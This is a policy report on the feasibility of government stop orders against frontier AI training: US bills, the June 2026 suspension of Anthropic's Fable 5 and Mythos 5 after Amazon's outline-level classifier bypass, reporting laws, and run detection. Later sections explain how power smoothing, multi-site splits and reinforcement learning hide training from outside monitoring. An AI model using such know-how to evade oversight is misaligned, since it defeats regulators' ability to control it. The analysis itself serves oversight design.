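# Operational feasibility of a government-ordered stop to a frontier AI training run

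## What a stop order would have to stop

A stop order is a binding government instruction to suspend the training, internal use or release of a named AI model. Governments would aim such orders at frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which a small number of companies build using vast computing power. In June 2026 the US government issued an order against two of the developer Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Members of Congress have since made four proposals that would give officials standing power to issue such orders. Whatever the legal basis, someone must make particular chips stop computing, often in a building the developer does not own. The speed of a stop depends largely on how the developer has arranged its machines and staff.

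### The machinery of a training run

A model consists of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine what output follows from a given input. Training sets those numbers. The software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far the output is from the target, then calculates and applies a small correction to every weight. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once.

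Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model, on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting that many at the August 2026 median price of about $3.38 per chip per hour would cost about $1.3 million a day, or $100 million over eleven weeks. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so the chips need about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. Frontier clusters have since become far larger.

The chips sit in servers, typically eight to a server for the H100, and the servers sit in racks that fill one or more halls. A fast internal network connects the chips, which must exchange results in every cycle because each handles only part of the model or part of the batch. A network failure therefore stalls the job about as surely as a power failure does. Storage systems hold the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state. Software called the scheduler assigns jobs to chips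 and can end those jobs. Fewer people work on the run than the amount of hardware suggests. A team of engineers watches it, and technicians, who may work for a different company, replace failed parts.

Training includes two different workloads. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data, and the chips must stay closely synchronized. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing in this stage is inference, which means running the model to produce outputs, in this case the attempts. Attempts can travel over ordinary data links, so a developer can generate them at one site and update the weights at another.

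*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogs the tools for an internationally coordinated halt. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, treats restricting training, post-training (the stages after pretraining) and inference as separate capacities that a government might need. It points out that if a dangerous system already exists, measures against training lose most of their relevance and inference has to be controlled instead.

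A training run may also be spread across several sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in 2023 across several of its own data centers. Other developers rent from hyperscalers, companies that operate very large data centers and sell computing power to others. Anthropic, for example, uses chips in the data centers of Amazon and Google. One project can therefore involve a developer, two or three hyperscalers, a landlord and several electricity suppliers, and perhaps only the developer knows which machines are working on which model.

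### Four things an order might demand

The cluster's operator and the few engineers with authority over the scheduler would have to carry out an order to stop training. Training runs as one large job or a few, on machines the developer can list. But stopping the job does not delete its saved checkpoints. A checkpoint from halfway through a run already contains a working set of weights, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run.

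Stopping internal use is a wider task. Internal use means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. The equipment that serves these models to staff is often in the same clusters that do the training. Much of the workforce uses them, as do automated agents that keep working when nobody is at a keyboard and may have started further jobs of their own. Somebody has to find and close every route by which staff and agents reach the models. Doing so also interrupts the company's ordinary engineering, possibly including tools that staff need to run the cluster, which is a reason to plan the order of steps before switching anything off.

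To withdraw a released model, the developer must close its apps and the connections through which customers' software calls the model, and cloud companies that resell access must do the same. The training run can continue meanwhile. Most of the disruption falls on customers, some of whom will have built the model into their own services. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it has no central service to close, and Barnett and colleagues consider it very challenging to prevent further use.

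A stop order would also have to secure the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer's security staff and storage administrators would do this work, and they need to know how many copies exist, where they are and who has had access. Cruder ways of stopping a run do little to secure the weights. Cutting the power to a building ends the computation but leaves every stored copy intact. Network isolation, which cuts the building's outside data connections, prevents copies from leaving over the network, but a run contained entirely in the building may continue.

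An order therefore has to match the danger that prompted it. Ending public access does nothing to stop a model from speeding up the design of its successor, and ending the training run does little to prevent theft by a foreign state.

### What the US proposals would let officials order

None of the four proposals is law. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, date from July 23, 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026). Section 8 of the bill deals with emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company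 to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The other two bills are more recent. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan has since released. The revision still lets the government block dangerous models, but the time limits and fines in the table come from the July text. A dash marks a detail missing from both the paper and the sponsors' November announcement.

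| Proposal | Who orders | What officials can suspend | How long | Penalties | Shutdown capability and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use, deployment | Provisional order up to 45 days; final orders up to 90 days, renewable | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | No explicit duty to keep a shutdown capability; no verification of compliance |
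| AI Kill Switch Act (July text) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Deployment; internal use in some cases; not training | No limit given | $20 million a day for breaking an order; up to $2 million a day for lacking the capability | Requires both |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger; release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous | — | Civil penalties, amount — | Capability —; government evaluators work inside companies |
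| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release, which needs prior approval | Until approval | — | Capability —; independent organizations evaluate models |

Neither of the two July texts fully provides for stopping a training run. FRONTIER covers training runs, but it does not explicitly require a developer to keep the means of stopping one, and it provides no check that the run has stopped. The Kill Switch Act requires both the means and the check but does not cover training. Neither text lists securing weights among its powers, although a FRONTIER order must describe corrective action, and officials could perhaps include that step there.

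The two also differ in when they allow an order. The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, such as a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or causing ten deaths, and the company has 15 days to report it. The company can appeal an order within 48 hours but must obey it in the meantime. A FRONTIER order can come before any harm, if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, are impending. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and may skip that step if the danger is too close. Notice is fair to an honest developer, but it also gives a dishonest one time to copy the model.

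The orders also differ in whom they bind. A FRONTIER order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who takes part in the suspended activity, which seems to include a cloud company hosting the run. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost over $100 million at market prices. That sum would buy roughly the eleven weeks on 16,000 chips described above, or about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations at the speed Meta achieved. But the Act binds only companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A developer with nothing on sale, such as the start-up Safe Superintelligence in mid-2026, would be exempt however large its training run.

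The SAFE AI Act would authorize more than a stop. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the Act's emergency power as targeted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. A limit is harder to police than a halt, because an inspector can see that a cluster is shut down, but enforcing a cap on computing power requires someone to measure what each job consumes. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would be available only after 18 months. Until then, officials could have the power to halt a model without most of the measures that would help them decide when to use it.

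MONITOR instead relies mainly on a license. Refusing the license before release avoids having to withdraw a model that customers already depend on. But a rule about release does not by itself end a training run or prevent the developer's own staff from using the resulting model.

### Five tests for any lever

In an appendix that addresses emergencies, Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown technically fairly straightforward while AI systems remain inside data centers. They are unsure it is feasible at all once a system has spread across personal computers. Their ideas for further research on that case include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons.

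The reassuring half of that view is plausible, since a data center has a fixed address and a countable number of power feeds and cables. But the paper gives it only one sentence, with no procedure or time estimate. Elsewhere, the paper grades how ready each tool is. Data-center controls get the top grade, meaning they face no technological hurdles, while controls that rely on software or special chip features get the lowest. The paper calls these grades preliminary, and the top grade fits a circuit breaker better than the "chip kill-switches" listed in the same entry.

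"Straightforward" can also mean several things. One is that the stop is fast, measured from the signing of the order to the moment the last relevant chip stops working on the model. Another is that the stop is complete. A command can end the main job within minutes but miss a second site where reinforcement learning continues, or a copy of the model on a research team's own servers.

Whether a stop can be reversed depends on what happens to the run's saved state. A pause leaves the developer with what it needs to resume the run, while termination removes, seals or destroys it. Under the July FRONTIER text, a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, so a method that ruined months of computation would do damage long outlasting the order. A stop could also harm others, since a building may house other companies' work, a power line may feed more than one customer, and a hospital may use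 the same model that officials want off the market.

Finally, methods differ in how much they depend on the developer's help. The developer's engineers know which jobs belong to the named model and hold the credentials to end them, so the quickest and cleanest methods tend to need their cooperation. An electricity supplier can act without them, but it cannot tell one job from another, so it can only cut power to everything on the line. If the site has its own power plant, the supplier may not be able to do even that.

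## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government relied almost entirely on Anthropic to carry out its order of June 12, 2026. Officials sent one letter, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models within five hours. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused a generally available model to be suspended.

### The release and the warning

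Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use its models to find and fix software flaws.

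Officials knew about the release in advance. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source said only that officials had received several notices and had not objected.

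Relations were already poor, partly because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military use and friction over Glasswing's membership. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, to which Anthropic then added about 50. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked. This was easy to do because a Glasswing partner is a known organization whose access Anthropic can revoke.

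Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, found the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used certain prompts to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the findings on Thursday, June 11. According to Herrera and Nolan, he raised them on a call scheduled for another purpose, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But a source told Cai and Haslett (2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*) that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios. The National Security Agency reviewed the findings and concluded that users could remove the guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With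 the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

### June 12

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime.

At about 1 p.m. Eastern, according to the company source in Axios, officials told Anthropic it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no details. The source in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also placed the 90-minute demand in the first call, but mentioned only Fable 5. Press reports that give a source for the deadline cite someone close to Anthropic, and the company's statements of June 12 and June 30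 leave it out. The deadline seems to have belonged to the phone demand and not to the export order, because it ran out at about 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the order arrived. Some later summaries, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), instead present it as the time allowed for obeying the order. Anthropic let the deadline pass while Amodei argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow.

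Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign national anywhere, including those the company employed. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and violating it would bring criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

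Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without public rulemaking, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The letter could apply to people inside the United States because export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

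Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic also had to cut off customers who bought the models through other companies. That night, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

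### How each side described the dispute

White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking. Another official, speaking to Fox Business, accused the company of "recklessness". People close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything and that nobody had told it what the threat was. The company publicly called the affair a misunderstanding.

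In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to act that Friday, and the models were still running when the letter arrived. The sides disagree over whether a demand with a short deadline and no details gave the company a real chance to cooperate.

On the technical question, the published evidence favors Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports, after two weeks of testing, that eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Officials may have had other grounds. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the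 White House had not raised this suspicion with it.

Anthropic conceded little about the danger. On June 12 it described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it acknowledged the exploit code and called the behavior "a borderline case" for its safeguards, but still maintained that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic conceded more in practice. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for official testing.

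### Nineteen days to restore access

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Talks at the Commerce Department the next day left the controls in place. On June 18 an Anthropic executive in Seoul was "very confident" that the models would return within days, but they did not return for almost two weeks.

On June 26, Lutnick's second letter let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version built for the public. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to approve Fable 5's return, according to Axios' *Powerful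 Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft followed.

Stopping was much faster than restarting because it required no agreement about the facts. To restart, Anthropic had to build and test a new safeguard, and several agencies had to accept it. The first letter also set no expiry date for the restriction, unlike the provisional orders in the July FRONTIER text. Even when easing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to change their scope again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

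### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic carried out the shutdown itself, and no official touched a machine. An earlier demand by phone had failed, but from 5:21 p.m. refusal could bring prosecution. Anthropic complied, though in the statement announcing the shutdown it disputed the evidence and objected to the process. It also repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

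The order worked despite doubts about its legality. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreign user's prompt may not count as an export, since the user never receives the model itself. Anthropic did not test that argument in court. Legion, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, eleven days into the suspension. The stop might have been slower if the developer had gone to court on the first night.

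Anthropic could comply so fast because it already had the means to withdraw a model from everyone, though not from foreigners only. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the difficulty of excluding only foreigners in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many requests come from other companies' software, internal tools and automated agents rather than a person logging in, and any of these systems may be passing on the work of a foreign employee. Some systems also switch to the newest model automatically, so a customer may not know which model it is using.

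An order that takes effect immediately can therefore be only as precise as the controls the developer has already built. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, which might make a similar order narrower in future. Officials may not have regretted how broad this order was. By the company's account, they had asked that afternoon for both models to be taken down entirely, and they got that result through the export letter, which used a power that applies to foreigners.

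The order was also narrower than the concern behind it, because it named only two models and left out Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had limited to roughly 200 organizations because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of those organizations kept their access. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, the technology companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited but did not yet have access, was turned away. An order that lists models by product name will miss closely related models unless it also describes the models it covers by what they can do or how they were made, though leaving vetted users alone may have been sensible in this case.

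### What the case leaves untested

The order withdrew access to released models, which is the kind of stop, of the four, that developers are best prepared for. It also caused less disruption than it might have, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could switch to an older Anthropic model. Officials did not order Anthropic to end a training run, and nobody entered a data center.

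The government also did not demand the weights, which stayed on the same servers. The letter probably barred foreign employees from handling them, but it did not require Anthropic to count the copies or add protection. Yet officials in Washington were worried at the time that adversaries might steal model weights, according to Insurance Journal.

Internal use is the largest gap. The order did not forbid American employees to use the models, and neither Anthropic nor the press has reported whether they kept doing so. A spokesperson declined to tell Reuters whether prominent foreign-born staff would lose access. Anthropic could probably have separated American from foreign employees, because US employers record each worker's citizenship or immigration status at hiring. Some use almost certainly continued, because Anthropic developed and measured the new classifier during the suspension, and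 researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. This work is hard to do without running Fable 5. Customers could tell on the night of June 12 that the model was gone, but not whether Anthropic's engineers were still using it.

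## How a government would know where training is under way

To stop a training run, officials have to know where the large clusters are, whether a particular cluster is currently training a model, and which model it is. They needed none of this in June 2026, when they were withdrawing two products by name. An order against an unreleased model could require all of it, and there is less evidence for each fact than for the one before. Commercial satellites photograph the buildings. Signs of training are harder to detect, and an operator can hide many of them. The model's identity is in the developer's own records, and usually only the developer's staff and chosen partners know it.

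### What developers must report

The United States once required companies to report nearly all of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the work, and who held the weights. Anyone who acquired a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a combined rated speed of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No similar federal requirement has replaced it.

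State laws have filled part of the gap, mostly for the later stages of a model's life. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that a developer must post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties. Training may have ended months earlier. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses, according to DLA Piper (2025). The list does not include the data center or the dates of training.

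SB 53 also requires large developers, which BillTrack50 defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These confidential reports summarize any catastrophic risk the developers find in their internal use of a model. A summary could alert California to a powerful model unknown to the public, but only once the model works well enough for staff to use it.

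Large developers must register with New York State by January 1, 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration gives the state a list of companies, most of them already well known. The Act also requires developers to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 72 hours. Such an incident could happen during training, so a report might reveal a run, but only after something had gone badly wrong. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

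Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also starts in 2027. From 2028 it adds annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records may well learn of a run, but a 100-day run can begin and end between annual audits.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to revealing a run in progress. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate chips well ahead, so they can often give notice before training ends. However, the threshold is low, so a notice does little to identify the few runs that might justify an emergency order. The 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3 405B would have passed it in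 about 18 days. The Act also does not require the developer to give the cluster's address, and it may not cover a model that a company keeps for purely internal purposes.

These notices also go to different offices, so California's emergency managers, New York's new digital office and the European Commission would each hold only part of the information. Under the US proposals, a federal official would sign the stop order, so someone would have to pass the information on to that official. The confidentiality that makes companies willing to report could slow this down.

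### Voluntary access and the White House accord

Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The main training run is normally over by then. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The longer period might have let officials see some models during the later stages of training.

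Another clause of the order invites developers to ask whether a model "under development" meets the government's threshold. A developer that asked early enough would alert officials to a run in progress. But developers do not have to ask, and the order does not mention training sites or dates. It also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

Officials may learn more in practice than the text provides for. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, argues that the administration already runs the equivalent of a licensing regime in near-total secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of organizations in September, asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Even on the critics' account, though, the government's leverage is over release, and developers engage with officials because they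 plan to release a model.

Britain has a comparable arrangement. In a written answer on December 3, a minister said that the country's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment and maintains relationships with their developers (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister was responding to a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, though a developer can continue training while a release is paused.

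In the newest US accord, signed on September 29, Trump and AI executives promised independent audits and protections against AI systems entering computers they should not, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published those it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors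 to finish.

None of these steps involves a company telling the government that a run has begun, where it is or when it will end. The auditors could become a useful source because they would be outsiders with a reason to look at internal records, but they would work for the company that hired them. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the buildings where other developers train, are not among the six.

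The White House task force behind the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, is also planning a reporting system for developers that would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027. Developers could use the same system to report large training runs if the government asked them to, but the task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting.

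| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Reveals a run in progress? | Reveals the site? | When officials hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, for the largest clusters | Before or during training |
| California SB 53 | In force | Only through a serious incident | No | Before release; about every three months on internal use |
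| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Only through a serious incident | No | Within 72 hours of an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2027 | Perhaps, through an auditor | No | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Often, above 10²⁵ operations | No | Within two weeks of crossing or foreseeing the threshold |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | If the developer asks about a model under development | No | Up to 30 days before other partners get the model |
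| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | No reports on runs; internal deadlines of December 31 and January 31 |

### What outsiders can see

Almost no current rule covers the site, but it is what outsiders can most easily find for themselves. The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so analysts can estimate how much power a building could use by counting and measuring the cooling units beside it or on its roof. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a site in the Memphis area that belongs to SpaceX's AI division, as the largest in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment.

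Such an estimate can be far off, because operators install spare cooling and a finished hall may stand half empty until its chips arrive. The error rarely matters for finding the biggest sites. Colossus 2, for example, would still be very large if the true figure were half the estimate. Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness. When Epoch AI launched the data set in November 2025, it estimated that the mapped sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. A government could find more sites by asking the hyperscalers where their data centers are.

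Electricity records are more precise. A customer that wants several hundred megawatts has to apply to the utility, often years ahead, and the utility then meters what it uses. Officials have used such records to find hidden cryptocurrency miners. A site with its own power plant can keep its consumption off the utility's meters, but gas turbines need air permits and give off heat. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal nonprofit, used a hired aircraft to photograph 35 turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, and its thermal images showed 33 of them running. The images showed roughly how much generating capacity was in use, but not what the chips were doing with the electricity.

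Chip sales are useful mainly for checking the total number of AI chips. Nvidia and a few other designers supply most of them, and their accounts show roughly how many they sell. But a chip often passes through a server manufacturer and a cloud company before a developer rents it, so the buyer named on the invoice may not be the user. The cloud company knows which customer has rented which machines.

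People inside the company can tell officials what a run is for, which photographs cannot show. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and it protects certain employees who go to the authorities. One engineer could tell officials which model is being trained, on which cluster, and when the run is expected to end. But officials cannot count on getting a tip, and they would need a second source before halting work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit sources abroad, but US law limits how far they may do this to Americans at home. US officials might therefore know more about a foreign run than a domestic one.

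### Telling training from inference

A cluster drawing full power may be training a model or running finished ones for customers, and the pattern of its power use can sometimes show which. In pretraining, the chips are synchronized and pause together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that such pauses could change a data center's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Inference for customers consists of many small, unrelated requests, so its total power draw changes more gradually and tends to follow the working day.

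Someone reading a fast meter at the substation could therefore probably recognize a large pretraining run whose operator had done nothing to disguise it. But operators have reason to smooth the swings in power draw, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described several ways to do this in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), including batteries and software that keeps idle chips busy with pointless calculations. An operator that uses these methods to protect its generators also removes much of the signal that the meter would pick up.

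Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw, because it consists largely of inference and may look from outside much like a busy service for customers. As developers devote more of their computing to this stage, a government will be able to identify a shrinking share of training from power patterns.

Network traffic is also limited as evidence of training. The heaviest traffic of a training run stays inside the building. If two sites train one model together, the company that owns the fiber between them can measure large, regular transfers. But encryption hides the content, and developers also move backups and training data over such links.

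Even if officials were confident that a cluster was training a model, they would not know which one. Developers run many experiments for each model they release. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased work rather than the final training of released models. The signs of training that officials detected might therefore come from a month of failed experiments.

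### How large a run has to be to stand out

Suppose a developer trains a model using 10²⁷ operations. This is ten times the threshold in California and New York, and about what the long-term trend in training suggests for the largest models of 2026. The number of chips the developer needs is the total number of operations divided by the number one chip can perform in the time available.

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large run, roughly 40% of its rated speed, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Completing a run of 10²⁷ operations in that time therefore takes about 290,000 chips. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site needs about 400 megawatts. A site that large is hard to hide because it needs a major grid connection or its own power plant, and its construction is visible from orbit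 for months.

The figures are different for newer chips. The table below assumes that a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and accounts for 2.1 kilowatts.

| Chip | Duration | Sites | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100 days | 1 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| H100 | 200 days | 1 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Blackwell | 100 days | 1 | 116,000 | 240 MW |
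| Blackwell | 200 days | 1 | 58,000 | 120 MW |
| Blackwell | 100 days | 4 | 29,000 | 60 MW |
| Blackwell | 200 days | 4 | 14,500 | 30 MW |

A training run that draws about 100 megawatts or less at each site no longer stands out, because many ordinary cloud data centers are that large. The market research firm Synergy Research Group counted more than 1,100 hyperscale data centers worldwide at the end of 2024. A developer that trains with less precise arithmetic, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model, could roughly halve the power figures again.

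Spreading a run over several sites requires fast links, and delays between sites can leave chips idle. Epoch AI's analysts nonetheless argued in 2025 that a developer could spread a very large run over about two dozen sites without losing much speed. A split would also have avoided one of the two reporting requirements in the 2023 US rule. Four sites with 29,000 Blackwell chips each would all have fallen below the rule's threshold for reporting a cluster, although the developer would still have had to report the run.

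A training run can also go unnoticed at a site that is itself too large to hide. The 100-day Blackwell run would occupy about a quarter of a site the size of Colossus 2, and the rest could be serving customers or running experiments. If such a site held about 500,000 chips, all of them Blackwells, and used them all for one run at the same efficiency, it would pass 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days and reach 10²⁷ in about 23. Real runs of that size lose some efficiency, and few developers would stop all their other work at the site for three weeks. Still, an official who waited for a quarterly summary could easily miss the run altogether, and an EU notice could arrive when it was more than half finished.

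Outside evidence is therefore most useful for locating training that runs for months at one new site on older chips, but frontier developers have been moving away from all three practices.

### What Anthropic let METR see

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The work shows what an outsider can learn with a developer's help, and how much the developer still controls. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By October, Anthropic had six METR employees in its offices using company equipment, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported.

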